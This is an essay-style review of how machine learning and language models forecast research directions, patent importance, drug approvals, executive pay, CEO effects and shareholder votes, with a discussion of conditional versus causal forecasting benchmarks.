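The measure was AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random pair that later became linked above a random pair that didn't. Guessing scores 50%. The best result was about 93% for new links and above 99.5% for pairs that would appear together in at least three papers.

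A high AUC can still be of little use to someone choosing a project. In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025), the best program had an AUC of 94%, but only 307 of 2 million pairs joined in the test period. On average, about 113,000 pairs that didn't join ranked above each pair that did. Nobody could read through that many pairs, so precision at the top of the ranking matters more than AUC.

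Sui, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, report this precision. They had a language model extract concepts from over a million papers, then ranked about 2 million pairs of a method and a possible use for it. These are the shares that joined within two years:

| | From December 2015 | From December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (base rate) | 1.4% | 1.75% |
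| Top 100 by shared neighbours | 30% | 23% |
| Top 100 by the new model | 49% | 72% |
| Top 100 by the new model, strictly new pairs only | 36% | 50% |

The last row leaves out pairs that an earlier paper had mentioned together under different names. The 2019 lift of 41 over the base rate is impressive, but a rule based on shared neighbours reached 13, so part of the task is easy. The 2015 column may be the fairer guide, because the team had seen 2019 results while developing another part of the system. The language model may also have learned from later papers which concepts belong together.

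In a small set of back-tests, Sui and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether a topic would grow or shrink in 96% of cases one year ahead and 83% of cases five years ahead. They have also frozen a set of forecasts from December 2025, which will allow the model to be tested without hindsight.

A research director might want to predict what a new programme would change. Sui and colleagues studied bursts of papers on a new combination of concepts, comparing each concept's later growth with that of five similar concepts without a burst. On 186 held-out bursts, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.56. But researchers may start a burst because they can already tell that a topic is about to grow, and matching on past data can't fully correct for that.

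### Which new ideas will matter

Forecasting which new combinations will be important is much harder. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, used a similar network for optics and quantum physics to forecast how many citations a new pair of concepts would receive within three years. The AUC was above 0.9 in most tests. But almost all pairs get no citations because nobody studies them, so a program can do well mainly by predicting which pairs someone will study.

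When Gu and Krenn limited the test to pairs of concepts that researchers did go on to study together, and predicted which would get at least 100 citations and which five or fewer, the AUC on later years fell to about 0.67. The AUC for choosing among new ideas is probably lower, since this test left out pairs with 6 to 99 citations. The program's top suggestion out of about 694 million unstudied pairs was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

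Patents have the advantage of being closer to products. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) studied the codes that patent offices use to classify technologies. It found that inventors begin to describe two technologies in similar words before any patent combines them. On average, pairs first combined in 2023 were already described in unusually similar words in 2006. Using patents from 2006 to 2010, the best model forecast strong new combinations in later years with an AUC of about 0.94. As with power engineering, the forecasts may have benefited from some hindsight, because the language model was built on one already trained on many patents.

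Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, tried to identify the important patents. They reasoned that an important patent is unlike the patents before it and like the patents after it:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

The measure judges how unusual a phrase was by looking only at earlier patents, so that a patent isn't penalised for being widely copied. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which thousands of later patents used. A General Motors patent from 1990 also used it, but scores lower because many earlier patents had already done so.

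The measure needs later patents, so it can't give a forecast on the day of filing. But with only about a year of later patents, a higher score predicted more citations in the following years, even after accounting for the citations a patent had already received. Moving from a middling score to the top tenth was associated with 20% to 25% more citations.

Among about 250 historically famous inventions, the average patent ranked above 74% of all patents by importance score, compared with 54% by citations. Pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth. Companies should also be careful about treating importance as profit, because moving from a middling score to the top tenth went with an increase of less than half a percent in a patent's estimated market value. A minor invention that blocks competitors can be worth more to its owner than a major one that others build on.

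### Which projects will work

A project with test results is easier to judge than an idea. In *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (2019), Lo, Siah and Wong used data on several thousand drug projects from 2003 to 2015 to forecast which drugs would win approval. New drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. The model's AUC was 0.78 after phase 2 and 0.81 after phase 3.

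The most useful facts included the trial's own results, how quickly it recruited patients and the company's record with earlier drugs. Most of these facts emerge only once a trial is under way, so the program is like a bankruptcy model that relies on signs that a company is already running out of cash. It can help an investor decide which late-stage drugs to fund, but it is much less useful for choosing which molecule to study.

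Language models can also be tested on the results of individual studies. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested whether models and neuroscientists could tell a paper's real summary from a version with altered results. The models chose the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the experts. However, recognising a plausible finding is easier than predicting it from a plan, and the altered summaries might also read less naturally.

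In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested whether language models can predict which of two ideas for improving an AI system will do better in experiments. They trained a language model for this task and let it search earlier papers. On papers that appeared after its base model's training cutoff, the system was right 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3, without the special training, did no better than guessing.

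On pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained system was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for 25 human experts. The experts may have done poorly partly because both ideas in each pair had already appeared in a paper. Expert judgment similarly added almost nothing among the Nigerian business plans, which had already been screened. The system was also right about 64% of the time on unpublished ideas, so some of its skill extended to ideas that no journal or conference had selected.

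### Which breakthroughs will come

The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes of $1 million each in 2000. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of them that year. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was made with AI.

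The forecast would have looked sensible based on past frequencies, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems since 2000, or about 0.04 problems per year. But that rate came from years in which AI could contribute almost nothing to such work.

Alexander sees this as part of a wider failure. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well in other fields. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, five years of errors in the same direction would happen only about 6% of the time. Forecasters could have raised their estimates after seeing the same error repeatedly, much as the program in the last section corrected for analysts' usual optimism.

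Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem, and there are good reasons to take their view seriously. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss proves little. Many questions about AI also depend on the same few developments. If one new training method works unexpectedly well, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science can all be too low at once, and ten misses are then little more evidence than one. People are also more likely to write about a surprising success than about a breakthrough that didn't arrive on time.

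The repeated errors are harder to excuse than the Millennium forecast because forecasters had a chance to adjust each year. To measure how bad the record is, someone would need to collect every question that forecasters answered in advance, including the dull ones, and check whether about 5% of the events they called 5% likely happened. The analysis would also need to treat each year separately, so that one surprising year didn't count as dozens of independent failures.

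Forecasters can also be too excited about breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of forecasting breakthrough technologies. It suggests that the magazine probably overemphasized scientific advances, and that tracking rapid improvements in components such as computer chips might work better. Part of the task would then again be forecasting a trend, which people can do fairly well, but a trend in chip performance wouldn't have shown exactly which mathematical problem AI would solve.

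### Can past data reveal a new strategy?

Felin, Zenger and Holweg, who study business strategy, argue that there is a more basic limit to forecasting from data. Felin and Holweg apply the argument to AI in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). Its main steps are roughly these:

1. A strategy is unusually profitable only if most people don't yet believe in it. Otherwise competitors would copy it, or bid up the price of whatever it needs.
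2. Past data records what people have already tried and believed. It contains no examples of a truly new strategy, or only failed attempts at something similar.
3. A model trained on this data extends its patterns, so it will tend to rate the new strategy badly.
4. A person with a theory of why the strategy should work can reasonably disagree with the data. The theory also shows which experiments to run, and those produce data that didn't exist before.

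They conclude that finding such strategies requires causal theory, and that prediction from past data can't replace it. Their main example is powered flight. Before 1903, attempts to fly a heavy machine had repeatedly failed, and respected scientists doubted that anyone would succeed soon. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, power and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get the measurements they needed.

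The first step of the argument is strong, for the same reason that a company's share price already reflects its expected success. The second is weaker, because most new things consist of familiar parts. In the materials science network, 290 of the 307 new links joined concepts that already had a neighbour in common. In power engineering, half of the 100 strictly new pairs that the model ranked highest came together within two years. New ventures also often resemble old ones. For example, a model can learn about a new tool-rental service from companies that rent out cars or holiday homes.

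Csaszar and colleagues argue that language models can help with the third step because they have learned from a huge number of cases how people respond to things, and can apply those patterns to a new situation, as they did in ranking new Kickstarter projects. Their training text also contains theories as well as outcomes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to maintain that AI can only repeat what is in its data. But a proof can be checked without waiting to see how customers respond, so it doesn't show that a model can tell which new business will be profitable.

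A different problem with the fourth step is that many people have believed in a theory against the evidence and been wrong, and we hear much less about them than about the Wright brothers. An investor who meets 50 founders with bold theories still has to decide which to back. A great new strategy may require a theory, but having a theory may still be a poor predictor of whether a strategy will succeed.

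These replies are mostly about ordinary novelty, so they don't refute the argument. Felin and his colleagues could answer that the 17 new links between more distant concepts matter more than the other 290. Gu and Krenn's results give that answer some support, since their program was much better at predicting which ideas people would study than which would become important.

Researchers could test this directly by rating a large group of ventures for novelty at the start, for example by how little their plans resemble earlier ones. A model and some experienced people would then forecast which ventures would succeed, and the people would write down their causal theory for each choice. If the model's lift stayed high among the most novel tenth, that would count strongly against the argument of Felin and his colleagues. If the lift fell to 1 in that group while the people still beat the base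 rate, that would be strong evidence for it. If both did no better than chance, neither data nor theory would help much in choosing such ventures.

The test would need many thousands of ventures, because big winners are rare, and the results would take years. Patents would allow a quicker version with far more cases, since half of Kelly and colleagues' measure, the similarity to earlier patents, can be calculated at filing. But the patent version would test whether a model can predict which new inventions others will build on, not which will make money.

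## Predicting what executives are paid and how much they matter

Executive pay is easier to forecast than profits or innovation because a board sets it directly, usually starting from last year's pay and what similar companies pay. It is much harder to forecast how a company will do under one chief executive rather than another.

### Why larger companies pay more

Company size is the best single predictor of a chief executive's pay. Gabaix and Landier (2008) explain this in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* with a model of companies competing for managers. If the best manager would raise any company's value by 0.01% more than the second best would, that difference is worth $8 million to an $80 billion company but only $1 million to a $10 billion company. The larger company can outbid the smaller one, so the best manager runs the largest company, the second best runs the second largest,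 and so on.

How fast pay rises with size depends on how much companies differ in size and managers differ in talent. The model gives

pay = D × R^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)

S is the company's own size, measured by the value of its shares and debt. R is the size of a reference company, such as the 250th largest in the country, and D is a constant that reflects how much talent adds to a company's value. γ is 1 if a good manager adds the same percentage to a company of any size. α describes how unequal companies are in size, and β describes how evenly talent is spread among top managers. Gabaix and Landier put α and γ at about 1 and β at about 2/3, so

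pay = D × R^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

If a $10 billion company pays $6 million, an $80 billion company will pay $12 million, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if every large company became eight times larger, R would also rise, multiplying pay by another 4. Pay would then rise eightfold at all of them, because they would all be bidding more for the same few managers. Gabaix and Landier argue that this can explain the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003, when the market value of large companies also rose sixfold.

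They estimate that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the most talented earns over 500% more. They inferred the 0.016% figure from pay, assuming that the market works as the model describes, so it isn't independent evidence that executives are worth what they are paid.

### How well models predict pay

Among the 1,000 largest American companies from 1992 to 2004, executive pay the next year rose with company size to the power of 0.37, close to the predicted cube root. Company size and the reference size explained 23% of the variation in the logarithm of pay. Adding the industry raised this to 29%, and giving each company its own constant raised it to 60%. Companies of the same size and industry therefore seem to have large, lasting differences in pay, although some of the increase to 60% comes from fitting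 noise with so many constants.

Quigley, Wowak and Crossland (2020), in *Board Predictive Accuracy in Executive Selection Decisions*, explained 57.3% of the variation in new chief executives' starting pay with objective facts such as the company's size, industry and recent performance. *The determinants of CEO compensation* (2021) found that pay persists from year to year and depends on performance and the executive's power.

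All these figures measure how well a formula fits the data used to build it. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat) tests the size model on later years. Average company value fell by 17% from 2007 to 2009 and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay moved in the direction the model predicts both times, but its fall was considerably larger than predicted. But pay would also follow share prices if a board granted the same number of shares every year, even if it never competed for a manager.

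Haimberg and Portnoy (2020), in *Predicting CEO Compensation in Non-Controlled Public Corporations*, tried to forecast CEO pay one or two years ahead for 100 large American companies without a dominant shareholder. They combined five years of data on each company's investment, revenue and earnings into one index. They used quantile regression, which here fits the median instead of the average. The index predicted revenue two years ahead quite well, mainly because a company with high revenue usually still has high revenue two years later. It predicted pay poorly, a result they call "statistically weak".

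They still use the gap between actual and predicted pay to label executives as overpaid or underpaid, and suggest that a better version of the model could replace pay consultants. This is premature, because when a model predicts pay poorly, a large gap may only mean that the model lacks information the board had. The sample also leaves out companies that merged or had existed for less than ten years, so it provides little evidence about pay at companies in upheaval.

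### Why predictable pay isn't necessarily deserved

Most boards set executive pay with the help of consultants, who compare it with pay at peer companies. If every board paid its chief executive 10% more than the previous year's peer average, pay would rise by 61% in five years, even if the executives and their companies didn't change. A program trained on those years would learn to add 10% a year and would forecast pay perfectly, but its accuracy would show only that boards had kept the same habit.

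Real boards do copy one another. In *Learning about the Details in CEO Compensation*, Hu (2018) recorded the share awards, options and performance bonuses of American chief executives from 2006 to 2015. She found over 1,300 combinations of payment method, vesting schedule and performance target, and a typical package used about five of them. A company's packages tended to resemble those its chosen peers had used the year before, and those of companies with which it shared a consultant or a director. Hu also notes earlier evidence that companies choose highly paid peers to justify their own pay.

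A more favourable explanation for copying is that boards learn from it. In Hu's data, companies moved towards the pay packages of companies that had performed well and away from those of companies that had performed badly. However, a successful company's package may have had nothing to do with its success.

Gabaix and Landier's model doesn't settle whether pay is deserved either. They point out that if executives' power over boards explained the whole rise since 1980, the average American chief executive would be "stealing" about 80% of his pay, which seems implausible. But their model also allows for contagion, in which a few badly governed companies overpay, others have to pay more to keep their managers, and pay can rise a lot everywhere. A well-run company may then be paying a market price that is high because of other companies' mistakes. A program that predicts pay from company size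 and past pay would be about equally accurate whether the price reflected talent or contagion.

A better test is whether executives who are paid more than usual go on to perform better. Quigley and colleagues treat the unexplained part of starting pay as the board's forecast of how good the new chief executive will be. They compare this forecast with the later performance of 766 executives appointed from 2004 onwards, who served six years on average, after adjusting for industry, year and the company's condition when the executive took over.

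The boards' forecasts were slightly better than chance. A 50% pay premium was associated with annual profits that were higher by about 0.45% of the company's assets. For a typical company in the sample, this would be $11.7 million a year, compared with $4.15 million in extra starting pay. But the premium added less than one percentage point to the share of the variation in performance that the researchers could explain. Among the third of executives with the highest premiums, a larger premium wasn't associated with better results.

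The link was also unstable. Among 498 executives appointed between 1996 and 2001, those with higher premiums did worse, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Quigley and colleagues suggest that boards became more careful after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened corporate governance rules. They may be right, but a model trained on the earlier executives would still have predicted the wrong direction for the later ones. Haimberg and Portnoy ran a similar test one to three years ahead and found no reliable link between unexplained pay and later results, although their sample of 100 companies was too small to rule out a weak one.

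### How much of a company's performance depends on its chief executive

The "CEO effect" is the share of variation in company performance associated with differences between chief executives. Researchers usually estimate it by adjusting for the year, the industry and the company, then measuring how much of the remaining variation is explained by who was in charge. Quigley and Graffin (2017) report that most estimates are near 15%. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) used 60 years of American data and found that the effect had grown considerably. In the University of Georgia's *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get?*, Quigley puts it at about 25%.

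This method can find an effect where there is none. Imagine 100 chief executives who each serve for five years, with profits that are completely random. Some will have a lucky five years and others an unlucky five, so their average profits will differ. On average, knowing who was in charge will "explain" about 20% of the variation:

(100 − 1) / (500 − 1) ≈ 20%

Using each executive's five-year average to predict a sixth year produces a squared error about 20% higher than predicting the overall average for everyone.

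Researchers disagree about whether the methods used in published studies adequately correct for chance. Quigley and Graffin defend the more advanced methods. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replies that much of the measured effect is still chance under more realistic assumptions about how luck affects companies. For example, good luck can last for years. If a company's main product happens to be in fashion for an executive's whole term, the company's average results under that executive will look very good, and a method that treats each year's luck as separate will overstate the executive's effect.

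Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, avoid this problem by testing on data that the model hasn't seen. They define the effect as

CEO effect = accuracy with company and executive facts − accuracy with company facts only

They studied 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years, mainly with boosted trees. Adding information about the executive did not substantially improve accuracy on the unseen data. They repeated the test with close to 100 other models and specifications and got consistent results. This is strong evidence that the large effects in earlier studies are a poor guide to forecasting. An investor who already has good data on a company shouldn't expect to learn much from standard facts about its chief executive.

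### Why executives may still matter

A company might collapse without a chief executive but do equally well under any of the ten people on the shortlist. All of them have passed many screenings, as had the Nigerian entrepreneurs whose success was hard to predict. If Gabaix and Landier are right about how small the differences in talent are, no test of this kind could detect them. An improvement of 0.016% in the value of a $100 billion company is $16 million, which is tiny compared with the normal variation in its profits.

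The company data may also already reflect the executive's effect. If a new chief executive doubles profits in the first year, a program given those profits can forecast a good second year without any data about the executive. With 1,779 executives at 1,245 companies, most companies probably had only one executive in the data. When such a company does well for years, it is very hard to separate the executive's effect from the company's.

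An executive's effect may also depend on the company. If a management style raises profits by two points at half of companies and lowers them by two points at the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it matters at every company. Duarte (2025) summarises a study in which Raffaella Sadun and co-authors recorded how over 1,100 chief executives in six countries spent their time. A machine learning program sorted the executives into "managers", who spent more time on operations and one-on-one meetings, and "leaders", who held more high-level meetings with people from several departments. These styles predicted company performance, but the fit between style and company mattered most.

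There is much more data on fit for ordinary workers. *Human Capital in Context* (Choi and Milone, 2026) uses the careers of 101 million workers at 8.4 million companies. Its model turns a worker's career and a company's description into two lists of numbers, and is trained to make the lists similar when the job lasts. About a quarter of the variation in fit depended on the particular pairing of worker and company, rather than on some workers fitting in well everywhere or some companies suiting almost everyone. If the same is true of chief executives, a model that gives each executive a single quality score will miss part of their effect. But the result may not apply to them, because their job is unusual and few people hold it at more than one or two companies.

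Boosted trees can learn that an executive suits one kind of company and not another, but only from data that describes the fit. *Contextualized CEO Effect* argues that standard data lacks this information. It uses neural networks to process executives' biographies and descriptions of their companies, and reports that adding this text raised the variation explained on unseen data by 3.54 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the text about the company, which could improve forecasts regardless of who was in charge. Biographies written after the results being predicted could also introduce look-ahead bias.

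Profit may also be too far removed from an executive's decisions. A chief executive can start a charity programme or an environmental policy largely by deciding to, while profits also depend on customers and competitors. An executive could therefore change a lot about what a company does without much measurable effect on its profits.

### Choosing directors

The results for company directors are more encouraging. In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) trained programs to predict how well new directors would do, then tested the programs on later appointments. Directors predicted to do badly did worse than a realistic pool of other candidates. They were more likely to be men, sat on more boards and had larger networks than the people the programs would have recommended instead. Companies with weak governance were more likely to nominate these poorly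 performing directors.

This is consistent with the result for chief executives, because the outcome is different. The 2018 version by Erel and colleagues measures a director's performance by shareholders' votes in later elections as well as by company profits. Votes are a reaction to the director personally, and like fundraising, they should be easier to predict than profits. The study also has the selective labels problem. The candidates the programs preferred never joined the board in question, so nobody knows how they would have done there.

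A program that predicts whom boards will choose could make the same mistakes as the boards. In *Recipes for Success*, Bilokha, Cheng and Hasan (2026) used machine learning to study who becomes a chief executive for the first time at listed American companies. For women, the best predictor was their position in social networks, and for men it was the breadth of their experience. A company that used such a program to draw up a shortlist would favour well-connected women, whether or not their connections made them better at the job. Large networks were more common among directors who predictably did badly.

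### Predicting who will be fired

Boards fire few chief executives, so forecasting dismissals, too, means finding rare cases. In *Predicting forced CEO turnover using machine learning*, Zeng, Lu and Berkman trained boosted trees on American companies from 1992 to 2008, tuned them on the next five years and tested them on 2014 to 2019. Each forecast covered a single year. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for two older models.

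Boards fired about 4% of chief executives a year in the test period. They fired 17% of the tenth that the program ranked most at risk and 1.3% of the tenth it ranked safest. This could help an investor decide which companies to watch, but most executives in the riskiest group were not fired. Some of the pay data may come from the same year as the dismissal, which would make the forecasts look better than they are if boards had already stopped granting new shares to executives they were about to fire.

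The program's ranking is more useful than its probabilities. It gave an average dismissal risk of 18% to executives whose companies' shares had done worst relative to their industry, and 8.5% to those whose companies' shares had done best. Even the lower figure is about twice the actual rate for all executives. The estimates are probably this high because Zeng and colleagues gave each dismissal at least eight times the weight of other cases in training, to stop the program from ignoring such a rare event.

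Executives who kept their jobs despite a high predicted risk of being fired tended to own more of the company and to chair its board. Those whom boards fired despite a low predicted risk had less power and often ran large companies in financial trouble. Zeng and colleagues suggest that directors may have fired some of them to protect their own reputations. For a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive, a low predicted risk is therefore not reliable evidence of good performance, since the executive may just be hard to remove.

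## Recommending how executives should be paid

A program that forecasts executive pay describes what boards usually do. Recommending a better plan requires an objective, a list of pay plans the board could offer and an estimate of each plan's effects.

Suppose the board of a $10 billion company can pay its chief executive either $10 million in cash or 0.5% of the company's shares, and wants to leave shareholders with as much as possible. The shares would cost about $50 million, so they are better only if they lead the executive to raise the company's value by more than about 0.4%. Many share prices move by more than that on an ordinary day, so even an excellent forecast of the company's value would be too rough to show which plan is better.

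### Separating effort from luck

A board can see profits and the share price, which depend partly on luck, but it can't see how hard an executive works or how carefully they make decisions. In 1979 the economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell independently showed that the best contract links pay to every outcome that gives information about what the executive did. According to the Nobel Prize (2016) summary of Holmström's work, this "informativeness principle" also covers outcomes that the executive can't affect.

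VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies, nearly all of which make large profits when oil prices rise, whoever runs them. A chief executive whose company's profits rise by 30% while its rivals' rise by 28% has probably done nothing special. A 5% rise while rivals' profits fall by 20% is much better evidence of good management. Pay should therefore depend on rivals' profits too, although the executive doesn't control them.

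Reviewing earlier research in *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics*, Blanco-Fernández (2026) notes that executive pay rises when results improve through luck but doesn't fall as much when they get worse. Some economists see this as a sign of weak boards.

The standard linear contract shows how much luck should matter. The executive receives

pay = s + b × result

where s is a fixed salary and b is the executive's share of the result. The result is e, the amount that the executive's effort adds, plus luck. Effort costs the executive ce²/2, so a higher c means that extra effort becomes unpleasant more quickly. The executive works until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, which happens at e = b/c.

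A larger share therefore produces more effort, but it also exposes the executive to more luck. The variance σ² measures how much luck makes the result vary, and r measures how much the executive dislikes risk. To accept the risk, the executive needs extra pay worth rb²σ²/2. The total gain for the company and the executive together is the value of the effort, minus its cost and the cost of the risk:

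gain = b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2

This is largest when

b = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

If rcσ² is 3, the executive should get 25% of the result. Suppose a forecasting model explains half the variance in the result using oil prices, interest rates and rivals' results. The board can then base the executive's pay on the difference between the actual result and the forecast, which cuts rcσ² to 1.5 and raises the best share to 40%. In this model of pay, effort and the total gain would both rise by 60%. Real chief executives of large companies get a far smaller share, partly because the swings in a large company's profits are very large compared with one person's wealth.

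A forecast used to set an executive's target must leave out anything the executive can influence. If it uses last year's profit, a good year raises the next target, so the executive has a reason to hold back. This is a problem for boards that want to use the most accurate earnings forecasts, because those rely heavily on the company's own past results.

A better forecast improves the contract, but the board still has to estimate r and c, which don't appear in any accounts, and set a salary the executive will accept. The benefit may also be smaller than the formula implies. Blanco-Fernández's review reports that the extra pay for bearing risk is often small, and that directors and shareholders rank the executive's attitude to risk among the least important considerations.

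### When a useless pay plan looks effective

To estimate what a plan would cause, a researcher might compare companies that gave their executives many shares with companies that gave few. But boards that expect good years may grant more shares. Suppose 200 companies do this, and that the grants have no effect on profits:

| | Board expected a good year | Board expected a poor year | Profits rose, out of all |
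|---|---|---|---|
| Large share grant | 56 of 80 rose | 6 of 20 rose | 62 of 100 |
| Small share grant | 14 of 20 rose | 24 of 80 rose | 38 of 100 |

Profits rose at 62% of the companies with large grants and 38% of those with small ones, but this difference disappears when companies are grouped by what their boards expected. Profits rose at 70% of the companies whose boards expected a good year and at 30% of the others, whatever the size of the grant. The boards' expectations affected both the grants and their apparent benefit, which statisticians call confounding.

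A machine learning program trained on these companies would correctly forecast better profits after a large grant. An investor could use that forecast, but a board that made a large grant because of it would gain nothing. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it wouldn't include the boards' private expectations. Confounding can also make a good pay plan look bad, such as when failing companies offer the largest grants to attract someone who can rescue them.

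### Can AI answer "what if" questions?

A board could ask a language model what would happen under each pay plan, instead of training a program on past pay. The wording of the question matters because a conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if an event happens, while a causal forecast estimates how much the event would change that chance.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows that the chance of an outcome if a decision is made can differ greatly from the decision's effect on that outcome. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion. The model's forecast was 62% if the United States paused the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model gave a pause only a 1.5% chance and reasoned that one would probably happen only after a severe shock, so the higher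 forecast didn't mean that it expected a pause to cause disasters. Similarly, a model might treat a board's decision to triple its chief executive's share grant as a sign that the board has had good news.

To get causal forecasts, FutureSearch tells its system to imagine advising the person who is about to decide. FutureSearch says this works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A pay decision usually meets the last three conditions but not the first, because a board decides as a committee. FutureSearch bases its confidence in the method on reading the system's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than a test against known effects.

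Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasters, tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

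Causal forecasts are hard to score because a company can't pay its chief executive two different ways in the same year and compare the results. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. They save a game at turn 60, copy it, change one thing in the copy and let it play on. In one pilot they gave a civilisation 500 extra gold, and in another they changed its government to a republic. They present these pilots as demonstrations and warn that skill in a simplified game may not transfer to the real world.

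*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger version, tested 24 models and replayed each saved game 1,000 times to find out how likely each outcome was. It gave the models one true fact about later turns and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

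That was a test of conditional forecasts. To test causal ones, the same researchers asked models how many people in a simulated epidemic would be infected within 20 or 40 days of a vaccination campaign. More capable models generally did better, and all 23 models in the comparison beat a rule that ignored the vaccine. But the prompt included the vaccine's effectiveness, and nobody can give a model the equivalent figure for a share grant.

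*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a more demanding causal test in the strategy game Freeciv, with 11 models and 11 kinds of change to a saved game. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but nearly all would have estimated the size better by predicting no effect at all. They also changed their forecasts about as much after trivial edits as after real ones. GLM-5.3 was the best at ordinary forecasts of quantities, but it beat chance by only about half as much as Claude Opus 5 when predicting the direction of effects. A board therefore shouldn't choose an AI adviser by its forecasting record alone.

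Setting pay requires knowing the size of an effect as well as its direction. In the example at the start of this section, the shares had to raise the company's value by 0.4% to be worth granting. If the true effect were 0.2% and a model estimated 0.5%, the estimate would have the right direction but lead to the wrong plan. When the models in *CivWorldBench* got the direction right, between 17% and 35% of their estimates were more than twice the true effect.

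The results for real experiments are much better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models researchers' published plans for studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The results became public only after each model's stated training cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers. For incomes with a standard deviation of $10,000, those errors would be $530 and $820.

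The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models that Vivalt tested, the true result fell inside the model's 80% range between 75% and 83% of the time. The sample favours studies with detailed plans and results that were easy to match to a question, and such studies may be easier to forecast. Still, this is strong evidence that AI can estimate the size of some real causal effects.

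One likely reason for the difference from Freeciv is that the models' training data describes thousands of similar trials. Boards don't assign pay plans to chief executives at random, so there is no comparable set of experiments for training or testing a model.

### Learning from close votes

When researchers can't run an experiment, they can look for cases where chance largely decided the outcome. If a shareholder proposal passes with 50.1% of the vote at one company and fails with 49.9% at another, the different results are mostly luck. So if many companies where proposals narrowly passed later differ from many where they narrowly failed, the difference is probably due to the vote.

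In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) used close votes to build a program that recommends how shareholders should vote. Proxy advisors are firms that give investors such recommendations, and the largest is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Bakker and colleagues started with more than 200,000 proposals at American companies from 2007 to 2024 and kept the 4,270 that finished within 20 percentage points of the vote share needed to pass, because investors usually know the outcome of the others in advance.

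They measured each vote's effect by the company's abnormal return over three days, meaning its share return minus the return predicted from general market movements. They then trained boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network, each once on proposals that passed and once on proposals that failed. For a new proposal, the two versions of each model predict the return if it passes and if it fails, respectively. The recommendation is to vote for whichever outcome has the higher predicted return.

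The first training period was 2007 to 2014. Bakker and colleagues retrained the programs each year on everything up to that point, and used their predictions for 2015 to 2019 to learn how best to combine them. They tested the combined program on 2020 to 2024, comparing returns when the outcome of the vote matched its recommendation with returns when it didn't:

| Distance from the pass mark | Votes | Extra return when the outcome matched |
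|---|---|---|
| Within 2.5 points | 181 | 1.51 points |
| Within 3.8 points | 296 | 1.17 points |
| Within 5 points | 388 | 0.97 points |
| Within 7.5 points | 615 | 0.93 points |
| Within 10 points | 816 | 0.76 points |
| Within 20 points, adjusted for other factors | 2,053 | 0.47 points |

These figures average about 1 percentage point. The last one is only weakly significant, but it comes from the closest votes, which are the most like an experiment. Returns were not significantly higher when votes matched the recommendations of ISS or its main rival, Glass Lewis. Bakker and colleagues had to use another researcher's estimates of those recommendations, inferred from how investment funds voted.

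A rule that rejects every contested proposal would be a useful extra comparison. The program recommended voting against 78% of proposals, so the rule would usually give the same recommendation.

### What the program knows about pay

About 24% of the 4,270 close votes, or roughly 1,000, concerned pay. For the test years, the published percentages imply about 470 pay votes out of 2,053: 332 say-on-pay votes, in which shareholders approve or reject the company's executive pay; 92 votes on plans to pay people in shares; and 44 votes on "golden parachutes", which are payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

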